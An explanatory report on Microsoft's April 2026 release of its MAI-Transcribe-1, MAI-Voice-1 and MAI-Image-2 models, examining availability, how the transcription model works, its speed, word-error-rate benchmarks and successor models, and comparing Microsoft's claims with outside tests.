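# Microsoft's MAI-Transcribe-1, MAI-Voice-1 and MAI-Image-2: the April 2026 release

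## What did Microsoft release on April 2, 2026?

On April 2, 2026, Microsoft gave outside software developers access to three artificial intelligence models it had built itself. MAI-Transcribe-1 turns speech into text, MAI-Voice-1 turns text into speech, and MAI-Image-2 makes pictures from written descriptions. Microsoft also sells access to models from OpenAI, in which it owns a stake, so the release put it in competition with a close partner as well as with Google and Amazon.

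MAI stands for Microsoft AI, the division that builds the company's own models. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, heads it. By the time of the launch, the division had also made general-purpose models and a system for coordinating medical diagnosis, according to The AI Economy's *Microsoft Debuts MAI-Transcribe-1* (2026). The division's Superintelligence team trains the models. Microsoft announced that team in November 2025, some months after it started using MAI-Voice-1.

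### What goes in and what comes out

MAI-Transcribe-1 converts speech in audio files to text. It accepts WAV, MP3 and FLAC files, covers 25 languages and detects which of them a recording is in. A university could use it to subtitle recorded lectures. At launch, the model could only process prerecorded files, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft launches new high-speed voice and image models* (2026).

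Microsoft's own staff were less clear about live transcription. *Introducing MAI-Transcribe-1, MAI-Voice-1, and MAI-Image-2 in Microsoft Foundry* (Moneypenny, 2026), a post on the company's developer blog, suggested the model for live captions at large events. But the *MAI-Transcribe-1 Model Card* (Microsoft AI, 2026), a technical summary with the same date, lists real-time transcription as out of scope until a later release. The card's workaround for live captions is to split the incoming audio into chunks and transcribe them one after another.

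MAI-Voice-1 converts text to speech. The developer picks a ready-made voice or supplies a short clip of a real person's voice, and can set the emotion of each passage. Microsoft's catalogue page for the model, *MAI-Voice-1*, lists narration for people with impaired sight among its uses. For example, a newspaper might offer a spoken version of every article.

MAI-Image-2 generates one PNG image from an English description of up to 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Each side of the image must be at least 768 pixels, and the total cannot exceed 1,048,576 pixels, the area of a square 1,024 pixels wide. The widest possible image is therefore about 1,365 by 768 pixels, which is small for print but large enough for an illustration on a slide. PowerPoint is one of the products for which Microsoft intended the model. MAI-Image-2 cannot edit existing photographs. Microsoft first offered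 editing in June, with a successor, MAI-Image-2.5.

### Foundry, the Playground and "public preview"

Developers use the models through Microsoft Foundry, a service for building AI applications within Azure, Microsoft's cloud-computing business. They do not download the models. A developer with a paid Azure account chooses a model and sets up access, and Microsoft supplies an internet address and a secret key. The developer's program sends audio or text to that address and receives the result, and Microsoft charges by the amount processed. The two speech models are part of Azure Speech, an existing line of Microsoft services with more than 700 voices of its own.

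In June 2026, Microsoft's Foundry listed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral, DeepSeek and xAI, among others. The OpenAI models included ones for transcription, speech and images, so for any of these tasks a developer could buy either OpenAI's model or Microsoft's through Foundry, on the same bill.

The MAI Playground is a website for trying the models without writing code. Visitors could record or upload audio, or type a description of a picture, and send comments to the model's developers. At launch it was open only in the United States. Microsoft AI now uses the name MAI Labs on the page for testing its newer voice model, *MAI Voice 2.1*.

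All three models entered Foundry in public preview, a stage at which any customer may use a service before Microsoft declares it finished. Microsoft says services usually move from preview to "general availability" and eventually to retirement. Customers pay for a preview but get fewer guarantees. Microsoft warns in its instructions for MAI-Transcribe-1 that there is no service-level agreement (a contractual guarantee of reliability), that some features may be missing, and that the preview "is not recommended for production workloads", meaning software on which a business depends. Moneypenny had, however, described both speech models as "designed for production use". The two statements are compatible if Microsoft thought the models good enough for real work but was not yet willing to guarantee them. The warning would still matter to a customer planning a call centre around them.

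### What was new

Of the three, only MAI-Transcribe-1 made its public debut that day. The release came together in these steps:

- August 28, 2025: Microsoft AI released MAI-Voice-1 inside Copilot, the company's AI assistant.
- October 2025: Microsoft AI announced MAI-Image-1, its first image model, which entered the top ten on LMArena, a website (now called Arena) where people choose between two models' outputs without knowing which model made which.
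- March 19, 2026: Microsoft AI opened MAI-Image-2 to visitors of the MAI Playground and to a few chosen business customers.
- April 2, 2026: Microsoft introduced MAI-Transcribe-1 and put all three models into public preview in Foundry.
- June 9, 2026: Microsoft revised the announcement.

MAI-Voice-1 was already seven months old in April 2026. Microsoft AI's *Two in-house models in support of our mission* (2025) presented it as the voice of two Copilot features, Copilot Daily and Podcasts, and of a storytelling demonstration in Copilot Labs, Microsoft's site for experiments. In April, developers gained access to the model and, subject to Microsoft's approval, could use it to create a custom voice from about ten seconds of someone's speech. The version in Foundry is dated December 18, 2025, so developers probably got a later build than the one Copilot users first heard.

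The 2025 post advertised speech with one or several speakers, but the April release did not include multi-speaker speech in Foundry. In November 2026, Microsoft still described that feature as coming "soon".

MAI-Image-2 had already been public for two weeks by April 2. TestingCatalog, a site that follows AI product releases, and AIAL's *MAI-Image-2*, a review of Microsoft's public summary of the model, both date its debut to March 19. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Image 2* offered API access only to select customers, such as the advertising group WPP, and promised it to everyone else "soon". Microsoft opened that access to everyone on April 2.

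Even MAI-Transcribe-1, which has a version date of January 23, 2026, was already in use by the launch. Microsoft had begun using it to transcribe what people said to Copilot. The company was also rolling it out in Teams, its meeting software, according to Microsoft AI's *State of the Art Speech Recognition with MAI-Transcribe-1* (2026). The change in April was therefore mostly commercial for Microsoft, which began renting out models it had built for its own products or was already running in them.

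### What Microsoft claimed

Suleyman (2026) made the main announcement in *Announcing 3 new world class MAI models, available in Foundry*. In one heading, he calls the models "Better, faster, and cheaper than our competitors," but the specific claims under it are narrower and differ in what they compare.

Microsoft AI called MAI-Transcribe-1 "the most accurate transcription model in the world across 25 languages". The claim is based on the model's average word error rate on FLEURS, a public test set of sentences read aloud. Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words in a transcript, divided by the number of words in the correct text. SiliconANGLE reported an average of 3.9%, or roughly four errors per hundred words. In a footnote, Suleyman ranked the model first in 11 of the 25 languages. In the other 14, it beat OpenAI's Whisper-large-v3 every time and Google's Gemini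 3.1 Flash in 11.

Microsoft also chose the 25 languages, which are the ones people use most in its products, so they include Danish and Finnish but not Bengali, which has far more speakers. The model card lists only 24. The missing one is presumably Norwegian, which Microsoft includes in its instructions for the model.

None of the speed claims compares a model with a competitor's, so even if true, they don't show whether any of the models is faster than Google's or OpenAI's. Suleyman said MAI-Voice-1 produces 60 seconds of audio in one second. This repeats a claim from August 2025, when Microsoft AI put the time at under a second on a single GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models. MAI-Transcribe-1 is 2.5 times as fast as Azure Fast, Microsoft's existing transcription service. Suleyman wrote that Foundry and Copilot users get pictures from MAI-Image-2 at least twice as fast as before,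 at similar quality. He did not name the model he was comparing it with, but SiliconANGLE took it to be Microsoft's previous image generator.

On picture quality, Microsoft said that MAI-Image-2 had debuted as a top-three model family on Arena. A ranking of families lists a developer's related models once, at the position of the best one, so the third-place family's best model can rank lower than third among individual models. The ranking dated from the debut in March and was a few weeks old when Suleyman cited it.

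In a heading, Suleyman describes the models as "cheaper" than the competition, but in the text he says that MAI-Transcribe-1, which starts at $0.36 per hour of audio, has the best "price-performance" of any large cloud provider. Price-performance weighs cost against quality, so a cheaper but less accurate service would not refute this claim. The phrase "large cloud provider" also limits the comparison chiefly to Amazon and Google, leaving out smaller companies that sell only speech technology.

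### The revision of June 9

Suleyman's page is now marked "Updated as of June 9, 2026", with no note of what Microsoft changed. Reports from the launch allow a partial comparison. The page's prices match those TestingCatalog and SiliconANGLE reported in April. The footnote about the 11 languages was already in Moneypenny's post, which Microsoft last changed on April 2. The claim about transcription speed matches *Microsoft Releases AI Models for Transcription, Voice and Image Generation* (Cloonan, 2026), a Dow Jones report from launch day.

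The one difference is that the revised announcement mentions the MAI Playground without limiting it to the United States. TestingCatalog had described the site as open only there, and IT Brief New Zealand's *Microsoft launches three new MAI AI models for Foundry* (2026) repeated the restriction on April 7. Microsoft had probably opened the site to other countries by June, or at least no longer wanted to advertise the limit. There is no sign that it softened or strengthened any of its claims about the models.

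### Whether the models are still available

Both speech models were still available in preview in late November 2026, almost eight months after the launch. Microsoft's *MAI-Transcribe-1*, the model's page in the Foundry catalogue, listed its stage as "Preview" on November 24, and the page for MAI-Voice-1 listed the same stage on November 26. Microsoft had by then moved on to successors, including the model in Microsoft AI's *MAI-Transcribe-2 is the fastest, most accurate and cheapest speech recognition model* (2026), which came out on September 3.

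The status of MAI-Image-2 is less certain. Microsoft's catalogue page for the model, *MAI-Image-2*, gave no release stage in May. In June Microsoft still listed it as a preview, beside three newer image models, and there is no later word from Microsoft on its status. LLM Reference, a tracking site, gives August 15, 2026 as the retirement date in its own *MAI-Image-2*. That date needs confirmation from Microsoft, because the site's *MAI-Transcribe-1* also has Microsoft retiring the transcription model on September 15, which the November catalogue contradicts. Withdrawal would not be surprising, since Microsoft has replaced its image models faster than its speech models. On November 17 it released MAI-Image-2.7, one of the models in Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026), and the division's website now directs customers to that image model.

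## How does MAI-Transcribe-1 work, and how fast is it?

MAI-Transcribe-1 consists mainly of an encoder, which turns sound into a numerical description, and a decoder, which turns that description into text. Microsoft has disclosed little about either part beyond its type. The AI Economy and the technology news site VentureBeat report that the encoder is "bi-directional" and the decoder is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models. Microsoft has not published a technical paper on the model, so any description of the steps from audio file to transcript has to rely on general knowledge of similar systems, such as OpenAI's Whisper.

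### From sound to text

A digital recording is a list of numbers, often 16,000 for each second of speech, that trace the changing air pressure at the microphone. Speech recognition systems usually begin by converting this list into a mel spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each pitch over time. The software cuts the sound into short overlapping slices, starting a new one about every hundredth of a second, and measures the energy of each slice in several dozen bands of pitch. MindStudio, a company that sells tools for building AI applications, says MAI-Transcribe-1 also uses a mel spectrogram. That is likely, since Whisper does, but Microsoft has not confirmed it.

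The encoder then converts each slice into a set of numbers and repeatedly adjusts them by comparing the slice with the others. A bidirectional encoder compares each slice with both earlier and later sound. In the sentence "The pear was ripe," for example, "pear" sounds exactly like "pair", and the word that shows which spelling is right comes two words later. A bidirectional encoder's numbers for "pear" can reflect the word "ripe".

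The decoder produces the transcript one token at a time. At each step, it uses the encoder's representation of the audio and the text so far to calculate a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It adds a highly probable token to the text and repeats this until the most probable token is an end marker. Because each token depends on the ones before it, such systems produce fluent, punctuated sentences but also sometimes insert plausible words that nobody spoke, especially where the sound is faint.

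Comparing every slice with every other takes a lot of computation for long recordings, because doubling the length quadruples the number of comparisons. Whisper avoids this by processing audio in 30-second windows. MAI-Transcribe-1 probably divides long files too. If so, when it transcribes an hour-long meeting, its encoder can use later sound only from within the current segment.

Microsoft trained the model on a mix of human-curated and machine-generated transcripts, The AI Economy reported. Machine transcripts are cheap to produce in bulk, but a model trained on them can pick up the mistakes of the system that made them. Suleyman told VentureBeat that most of the gains in speed, efficiency and accuracy came from the model's architecture and data, but he did not explain which features of the architecture were responsible.

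### Why it suits finished recordings

A system with a bidirectional encoder can use all the later audio in a finished recording, but with live speech it must either wait for more sound or work from an incomplete clip.

The workaround in Microsoft's model card is to cut live audio into chunks. With five-second chunks, the first word of each chunk waits almost five seconds before the model receives it, however fast the model is. One-second chunks shorten the wait, but they give the encoder much less context and split more words.

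In its model card, Microsoft AI listed real-time transcription as unsupported but also suggested that call centres "transcribe calls in real time". It also called the model "a good choice for real-time tasks", such as dictation, in its launch post.

Dictation is easier because the speaker stops and waits for the text, so the software can send each utterance to the model once it is complete. Copilot's Voice Mode and dictation feature, which both use MAI-Transcribe-1 according to Moneypenny, probably work this way. Microsoft's catalogue describes the model as delivering "batch transcription whenever the user speaks", which is consistent with this, since batch transcription means transcribing complete recordings. Captioning someone who talks for an hour without stopping is harder, and there it is safer to assume that the card's "unsupported" applies.

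### What developers send and receive

Developers use the model through LLM Speech, a Microsoft interface for transcription. They send the audio file and the model's name in a single request. They can also add a language code to restrict the model to one language instead of relying on automatic detection.

At launch, an audio file could be no larger than 200 MB. That is enough for about 19 minutes of uncompressed stereo sound at CD quality, or nearly three and a half hours of MP3 at 128 kilobits per second. Microsoft had raised the limit to 300 MB by June. Demonstration files on the MAI Playground could be no larger than 10 MB.

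The reply is in JSON, a text format that programs can process easily. The card's sample reply contains the recording's length in milliseconds, the full transcript, and a list of phrases. Microsoft's *LLM Speech for speech transcription and translation*, the instructions for the interface, explains that this list holds details of each segment and word, such as when it starts, but in the sample reply for MAI-Transcribe-1 the list is empty. If real replies also leave it empty, developers get a transcript without timestamps and need another tool to make subtitles, one of the uses Microsoft recommends in the card. The interface's confidence score is always zero, so a program cannot use it to pick out doubtful passages for a person to check.

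Three functions were missing at launch:

- Diarization marks which speaker said which words.
- Streaming transcribes speech as it arrives.
- Keyword biasing, which Microsoft first called context biasing, lets a developer supply names and technical terms that are likely to come up.

A demonstration in the launch post shows why the first and last of these matter. People at the start of an office meeting talk in Spanish mixed with English, then switch to English when someone joins them. The model handles the switch, but the transcript is one unbroken paragraph, so a reader has to guess who is speaking. When someone asks whether the transcription model is on, the transcript gives its name as "my transcribe one".

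Developers also could not give MAI-Transcribe-1 written instructions, for example about how to format the text, although LLM Speech allows this with another of Microsoft's models.

### How long an hour of audio takes

At launch, Microsoft gave only a relative speed for MAI-Transcribe-1, 2.5 times that of Azure Fast. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, found that the model transcribed about 69 seconds of audio per second of processing. At that rate, a one-hour recording takes about 52 seconds. If Microsoft measured speed in a similar way, Azure Fast would need a little over two minutes for the same file.

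MAI-Transcribe-1 was the fastest of the five most accurate models Artificial Analysis had tested by then. Uploading a single file may take longer than transcribing it, since a 200 MB file takes 80 seconds to upload on a 20-megabit-per-second connection.

The speed comparison leaves out the older service's wider range of features and languages. The older service could separate speakers, and it accepted recordings of up to two hours or 300 MB. Microsoft's *Azure Speech Speech to text*, the catalogue entry for the company's established transcription services, lists more than 140 supported locales, meaning languages and regional variants. In April, MAI-Transcribe-1 did not support some of these languages, including Greek and Ukrainian.

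According to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Transcribe-1.5* (2026), published on June 2, the first successor to MAI-Transcribe-1 transcribes an hour of audio in under 15 seconds. Artificial Analysis' *Microsoft has released MAI-Transcribe-1.5* (2026) supports this with an outside measurement of about 276 times real time, or 13 seconds for an hour of audio. That is four times as fast as MAI-Transcribe-1, slightly short of the "up to 5x" in Microsoft AI's *MAI-Transcribe-1.5 Model Card* (2026). Microsoft attributes the gain to better handling of long recordings but does not describe the change.

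MAI-Transcribe-2 followed on September 3. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Transcribe-2 Model Card* (2026) reports that the model transcribes an hour of audio in about 10 seconds. eWeek's *Microsoft Takes on OpenAI and Google With 10-Cent AI Transcription* reports a median speed of 410.7 times real time in Artificial Analysis' tests, or just under 9 seconds for an hour of audio. Microsoft says the model was about 10 times as fast as OpenAI's GPT-Transcribe and almost 5 times as fast as Google's Gemini 3.5 Transcribe in the same tests.

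Few people would notice the difference between 52 seconds and 9 seconds when transcribing one meeting. But a broadcaster transcribing 10,000 hours of recordings one after another would need about six days with MAI-Transcribe-1 and about one day with MAI-Transcribe-2.

| Model | Release in 2026 | Languages | Measured speed | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Transcribe-1 | April 2 | 25 | An hour of audio in about 52 seconds | First version |
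| MAI-Transcribe-1.5 | June 2 | 43 | An hour in about 13 seconds | Keyword biasing |
| MAI-Transcribe-2 | September 3 | 60 | An hour in about 9 seconds | Diarization, word timestamps |
| MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming | October 1 | 60 | Final text about 0.13 seconds after speech ends | Live transcription |

### Keyword biasing

With MAI-Transcribe-1.5, a developer can attach up to 200 keywords to a request, such as the names of the people in a meeting or the drugs a clinic prescribes. The model then favours those words when the audio is ambiguous, according to Microsoft's *MAI-Transcribe-1.5*.

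Microsoft AI illustrated this with a speaker handing out tasks to five colleagues. Without a list, the model wrote "Sean" for Shaun, "Oif" for the Irish name Aoife, "Societal" for the Mexican name Xochitl, and "Soren" for Søren. It spelled only Niamh, another Irish name, correctly. With a list of 18 names, it spelled all five correctly.

The list supplies the spellings of Aoife and Xochitl, which are rare names that are hard to spell from their sound. It also shows which spelling this person uses, Shaun or Sean, which the recording can't reveal because the two names sound the same. The other 13 names on the list, including Siobhán and Wojciech, belonged to nobody the speaker mentioned, and none of them appeared in the transcript. That matters because a system that favoured listed words too strongly would insert them where nobody had said them.

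Microsoft says only that the model uses context to decide when to apply the list. Engineers generally build such a function in one of two ways. They raise the probability of listed words as the decoder chooses each token, or they give the model the list as extra input alongside the audio. Microsoft's references to a "keyword context" suggest the second method but don't confirm it.

Microsoft reported up to 30% fewer errors on FLEURS with keyword biasing, but did not explain how it chose the keywords. If it took them from the correct transcripts, the result is close to a best case, since customers have to guess in advance which names will come up.

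The June model also offered a choice of transcript style. By default it edited transcripts for readability, while a "verbatim" setting kept filler words and false starts. Microsoft AI presented configurable styles as a new feature of MAI-Transcribe-2 in September, but its instructions had already described the verbatim setting in June.

### Speaker labels and live text

MAI-Transcribe-2's sample reply fills in the list that was empty in the first model's sample. Each phrase has a speaker number, a start time and a duration. For example, speaker 0 says "Gotcha." 80 milliseconds into the recording, and speaker 1 answers at 800 milliseconds. The model can also time individual words, so an editor can cut a podcast by deleting words from its transcript. Diarization separates the voices but doesn't identify them, so someone still has to match speaker 0 to a name.

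Microsoft introduced a separate model for live transcription, MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming, on October 1 in Microsoft AI's *Our first streaming transcription model debuts at no. 1 on Artificial Analysis* (2026). It produces provisional text while a person is still talking and corrects it as more audio arrives. The first words appear a little over 100 milliseconds after the audio arrives, according to Microsoft figures reported by the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn in *微软上新三款语音AI模型* (李). Microsoft has not explained how the model's encoder differs from the batch version's. Streaming encoders generally use only past audio or wait a fraction of a second to hear what follows.

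For a live system, the useful measure of speed is the delay after someone stops talking. In a voice assistant, that delay adds to the time the assistant takes to work out an answer. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-WER Streaming* (2026) says the company uses software to detect the end of speech, then measures the time to the first provisional text and to the first final text. Wallstreetcn reported that Microsoft's model took about 0.12 seconds to produce provisional text and 0.13 seconds to produce final text. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Microsoft's MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming claims the top speech-to-text accuracy spot* (2026) also gives the 0.13-second figure.

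Some competitors are faster. Cartesia's Ink Preview took about 0.11 seconds to produce the final text, and Deepgram's Flux took 0.02 seconds in June, though both made more errors. Grok Voice Transcribe 2.0, the previous accuracy leader, took 0.49 seconds, which is long enough to notice in conversation.

Live transcription also offers fewer functions. In early December 2026, Microsoft AI's *MAI Transcribe 2* listed diarization (labeling who is speaking), word timestamps and keyword biasing for the batch model but not for the streaming model. The streaming model's error rate was slightly higher, at 2.5% against 2%, on a test that uses the same recordings for both types. A company that wants both live captions of a meeting and a record of who said what therefore has to transcribe the meeting twice, once as it happens and once from the finished recording.

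## Was MAI-Transcribe-1 the most accurate transcription model?

In Microsoft's own test, MAI-Transcribe-1 had the lowest average error rate of five models across 25 languages. On launch day, Artificial Analysis ranked it fourth in a test of English. Both results can be correct, because the tests used different recordings, languages and competitors. Both tests measured accuracy by word error rate (WER), which depends a good deal on what the tester counts as an error.

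### How word error rate works

To find the errors, a program lines up a transcript with the correct text, called the reference, in the way that requires the fewest changes. Testers call wrong words substitutions, missing words deletions and added words insertions:

WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words in the reference

Suppose an announcer says "the train leaves at ten past six from platform four" and a model writes "the train leaves ten past sixty from the platform four". The model has left out "at", replaced "six" with "sixty" and added "the". That is three errors against a ten-word reference, a WER of 30%. The WER can exceed 100% because a model can add any number of words. If someone says only "yes" and the model writes "yes I will be there soon", the WER is 500%.

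WER counts all errors equally. The extra "the" in the example is harmless, but "sixty" makes the announcement useless. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026) gives a starker example, in which a suspect tells the police "I was at home". The transcripts "I was home" and "I was not at home" both have a WER of 25%.

Spelling and number formats also affect the score. A strict comparison would treat "colour" and "color" as different words, so testers usually convert both texts to a common form first. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text Benchmarking Methodology* describes dozens of rules for this. They remove capital letters and "um", accept British and American spellings, and treat "twenty five" and "25" as equal. Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) did not convert numbers in *Beyond Word Error Rate* because they were studying dictation, where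 the user has to fix a number in the wrong format by hand. Under their rule, "the train leaves at 10 past 6 from platform 4" has three errors and scores 30%, the same as the garbled version above, while under Artificial Analysis' rules it has no errors.

Three of MAI-Transcribe-1's 25 languages, Chinese, Japanese and Thai, are written without spaces between words, so testers must choose whether to count errors by word or by character. If a sentence has ten characters and software divides it into five words, one wrong character gives an error rate of 20% by words and 10% by characters. Mansoor and colleagues count each Chinese character as a unit. Microsoft does not explain in its launch documents which method it used. The choice affects the average, but the comparison between models is still fair as long as Microsoft applied the same method to each.

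Some languages are written in two alphabets, which can make the score meaningless. Microsoft left Serbian out of its latest results because some models write it in Cyrillic letters and others in Latin ones. Without conversion, a flawless transcript would have a WER of 100% if the reference transcript used the other alphabet.

### Microsoft's result on FLEURS

Microsoft based its accuracy claim on FLEURS, a test set that Google researchers released in 2022. It contains about 2,000 sentences from English-language Wikimedia sites, along with translations of those sentences into 101 other languages. Native speakers read the sentences aloud, producing about 12 hours of recordings per language. Because the content is the same in every language, FLEURS is convenient for comparing a model's performance across languages.

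FLEURS is also an easy test in some respects, because people reading prepared sentences do not interrupt each other, start again or trail off. Harrington and colleagues report that the best systems on one popular leaderboard get about 2% of words wrong in read speech but 5% to 12% in spontaneous speech. The FLEURS test sentences are public, so a developer can train a model on them, deliberately or by accident, and get a score that overstates the model's accuracy. There is no evidence that Microsoft did this.

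VentureBeat reported that MAI-Transcribe-1 averaged 3.8% across its 25 languages, while SiliconANGLE and a later Microsoft page put the figure at 3.9%. The difference is one word in a thousand and does not affect the ranking. VentureBeat also gave the number of languages in which the model beat each rival:

| Rival | Developer | Languages in which MAI-Transcribe-1 was more accurate |
|---|---|---|
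| Whisper-large-v3 | OpenAI | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Google | 22 of 25 |
| Scribe v2 | ElevenLabs | 15 of 25 |
| GPT-Transcribe | OpenAI | 15 of 25 |

The model came first in only 11 languages, so at least one rival was more accurate in each of the other 14. Scribe v2 and GPT-Transcribe each did better in ten languages, assuming there were no ties. All of these are among the 14, so both rivals must have beaten Microsoft's model in at least six of the same languages.

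A model can trail in most languages and still have the lowest average error rate. Suppose one model has an error rate of 4% in each of three languages, while a rival has 3% in two of them and 9% in the third. The rival is more accurate in two of the three languages, but its average is 5%. MAI-Transcribe-1 apparently benefited in the same way, because it was seldom far behind and its rivals did badly in some languages.

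That consistency is valuable to a company that transcribes meetings in twenty countries and wants a single supplier, but it matters much less to a call centre that works only in Spanish. For a customer that needs only one of the 25 languages, a competitor was more likely than not to have a better model, according to Microsoft's own test.

### Which Gemini?

Microsoft's launch documents give different names for the Google model it tested. Microsoft AI named Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in its launch post but Gemini 3.1 Flash in its model card from the same day. The footnote in Moneypenny's post also lists Gemini 3.1 Flash. VentureBeat used both names for the same result of 22 languages out of 25.

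Flash-Lite is almost certainly correct. The Decoder's *Microsoft's MAI-Transcribe-1 runs 2.5x faster than its predecessor* reproduces Microsoft's chart of the results by language, with a caption naming Flash-Lite. Microsoft AI also listed "Gemini-flash-lite" among the competitors in its next FLEURS results, published in June. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* includes Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite but no Gemini 3.1 Flash.

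Flash-Lite is one of Google's smaller, cheaper models. In late November, its error rate on that leaderboard was 3.4%, against 2.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Microsoft called its model the most accurate in the world across 25 languages without comparing it with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

A later test suggests that including Gemini 3.1 Pro could have changed the result. In September, Microsoft published FLEURS results for 60 languages that included Google's model. DoNews' *微软最强转录 AI 模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Gemini's average error rate as 5.3% when the testers specified the language and 5.8% when the model had to detect it. Microsoft's MAI-Transcribe-2 averaged 5.2% both ways. Since Gemini was only a tenth of a point behind MAI-Transcribe-2 when the language was specified, it may well have matched or beaten MAI-Transcribe-1. The two tests cover different languages, though, so this isn't certain.

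### The outside test

On April 2, Artificial Analysis reported that MAI-Transcribe-1 had an error rate of 3.0% on AA-WER, the company's own index of transcription accuracy. The model ranked fourth, behind Scribe v2 (2.3%), Gemini 3.1 Pro (2.9%) and Mistral's Voxtral Small (2.9%).

AA-WER covers about eight hours of English from three collections:

- AA-AgentTalk, with half the weight, consists of 469 recordings of people reading scripted requests, such as a customer asking for a payment plan. Artificial Analysis made these recordings and keeps them private.
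- VoxPopuli, with a quarter of the weight, consists of 628 short extracts from speeches in the European Parliament.
- Earnings22, also with a quarter of the weight, consists of six long extracts from calls in which companies discuss their results with investors.

According to Artificial Analysis, MAI-Transcribe-1.5 had error rates of 2.0%, 1.6% and 4.0% on the three collections. Its overall error rate of 2.4% is half of the first figure plus a quarter of each of the others. The six earnings calls and the 469 scripted recordings therefore contributed equally to that rate, at 1.0 percentage point each.

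The biggest difference between the two tests is that AA-WER uses only English, which makes up one twenty-fifth of Microsoft's FLEURS average. A model could therefore come last in English and still win on FLEURS, and its English results don't show how well it transcribes Thai. AA-WER also uses recordings of executives improvising answers, while FLEURS uses volunteers reading encyclopedic sentences.

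The set of competing models also differed. Of the three models ahead of MAI-Transcribe-1, Microsoft had tested only Scribe v2, which is also the only one with a substantial lead, at seven words in a thousand. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Voxtral Small were ahead by one word in a thousand, which is too little for a customer to notice and could easily disappear with a different set of recordings.

Mistakes in the reference transcripts can have a much larger effect. Artificial Analysis' *AA-WER v2.0* (2026) reports that the company checked the public transcripts of VoxPopuli and Earnings22 by hand and found many errors, such as "third counties" where the speaker said "third countries". After it corrected them, the models' error rates fell by an average of 3.5 percentage points on VoxPopuli and 5.6 points on Earnings22. Both falls are several times the gap between first and fourth place in April.

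The test contradicts Suleyman's statement to VentureBeat that Microsoft's new models were "the very best in the world for transcription", because the best model for English in April was Scribe v2. It does not refute Microsoft's written claim, which was about an average across 25 languages.

### Noise, accents and overlapping speech

Microsoft AI said at the launch that MAI-Transcribe-1 reliably handled background noise, poor recordings and people talking over each other. It offered three demonstrations, set in a café, an office and a concert, but no error rates. The café and concert transcripts read well, but Microsoft chose the clips, and three examples don't show how often the model fails.

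AA-WER is the closest thing to an outside test of these claims. About 30% of the recordings in AA-AgentTalk have background noise, and the speakers represent 17 groups of accents. Some of them speak quickly, quietly or slightly out of breath. The earnings calls include overlapping speakers. But Artificial Analysis publishes one score for each collection, not separate scores for noisy recordings or particular accents. MAI-Transcribe-1 kept its overall error rate to 3.0% despite these conditions, but that average could hide a serious weakness with one accent.

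Other systems do have such weaknesses. Mansoor and colleagues tested eleven live transcription systems, none of them Microsoft's, on messages that one person read aloud. In a quiet room, Zoom's and OpenAI's systems had almost equal error rates, at 7.4% and 7.3%. But when the speaker whispered, Zoom's error rate rose to 34.7% and OpenAI's only to 8.8%, mainly because Zoom's system left out 28% of the words.

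Accents and natural conversation can cause transcription errors even in good recordings. Harrington and colleagues tested CrisperWhisper, a variant of OpenAI's Whisper, on existing recordings of thirteen young men from the English cities of Bradford and Leicester. The men were chatting in a quiet room with microphones worn around the neck. CrisperWhisper got around 10% of the content wrong, and most of its substitutions changed the meaning. For example, "music or radio" became "music already". MAI-Transcribe-1 might do better, since it beat the standard Whisper model in every language on FLEURS, but its FLEURS score doesn't show how much better it would do on conversations like these.

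Microsoft has since published results on harder recordings, but only for a much newer model. *MAI-Transcribe-2.5* (2026), Microsoft's December 3 announcement of that model, reports the lowest error rate of any model tested on WildASR. *Back to Basics* (2026), which introduced WildASR, describes a test in English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean that examines the effects of the surroundings, the speaker and the language separately. This can reveal weaknesses that an overall average hides, but Microsoft does not give the individual error rates in the text of its announcement.

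In the same announcement, Microsoft reports that MAI-Transcribe-2.5 ranks first on a leaderboard run by the company David AI, and describes the result as independent. The leaderboard uses unscripted conversations between native speakers in 21 languages. It is probably the most relevant of the multilingual tests Microsoft has cited for a business that records real calls, because it covers a wider range of languages than AA-WER and, unlike FLEURS, uses natural speech.

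For meetings, Microsoft used a stricter measure, cpWER, that also penalizes a model for attributing words to the wrong person. The scoring program joins everything each person said, tries every way of matching the model's speaker labels to the real speakers, and keeps the match with the fewest errors. If the model attributes one of Anna's sentences to Ben, the words count as missing from her text and added to his, even if the model spelled them correctly. MAI-Transcribe-2.5 came first on Chinese meetings and second on English ones, behind Nvidia's Nemotron. MAI-Transcribe-1 could not have competed because it did not label speakers.

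### Did accuracy improve?

The average FLEURS error rates that Microsoft publicized rose from 3.8% for MAI-Transcribe-1 in April to 4.86% for MAI-Transcribe-1.5 in June and 5.2% for MAI-Transcribe-2 in September, but each average covers more languages than the one before. The added languages, such as Assamese, Odia and Nepali, are mostly ones for which developers have less recorded speech to train on, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean the models got worse.

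The fair comparison is on the original 25 languages, where accuracy improved. Microsoft reported that the error rate fell from 3.9% with MAI-Transcribe-1 to 3.7% with MAI-Transcribe-1.5. Microsoft AI reports an average of 3.4% for MAI-Transcribe-2 on the "top 25 languages", which are presumably the same ones.

These figures also imply that the added languages are harder, with an average error rate of about 6.5%, compared with 3.4% for the top 25. An average of 5.2% over 60 languages means that the 60 error rates add up to 312 points. The top 25 account for 85 of those points, which leaves 227 for the other 35 languages. The same calculation for MAI-Transcribe-1.5 gives about 6.5% for the 18 languages it added.

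Microsoft's competitors had more trouble with the longer list. DoNews reports that GPT-Transcribe had an average error rate of 10.4% over the 60 languages and Whisper 22.8%, even when the testers specified the language. In April, GPT-Transcribe had matched or beaten Microsoft's model in ten of the 25 main languages, so its average over the 60 probably reflects very poor results in a minority of them rather than mediocre results in all.

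| Model | FLEURS average, all languages tested | FLEURS average, main 25 languages | AA-WER at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Transcribe-1 | 3.8% (25 languages) | 3.8% | 3.0%, fourth |
| MAI-Transcribe-1.5 | 4.86% (43 languages) | 3.7% | 2.4%, third |
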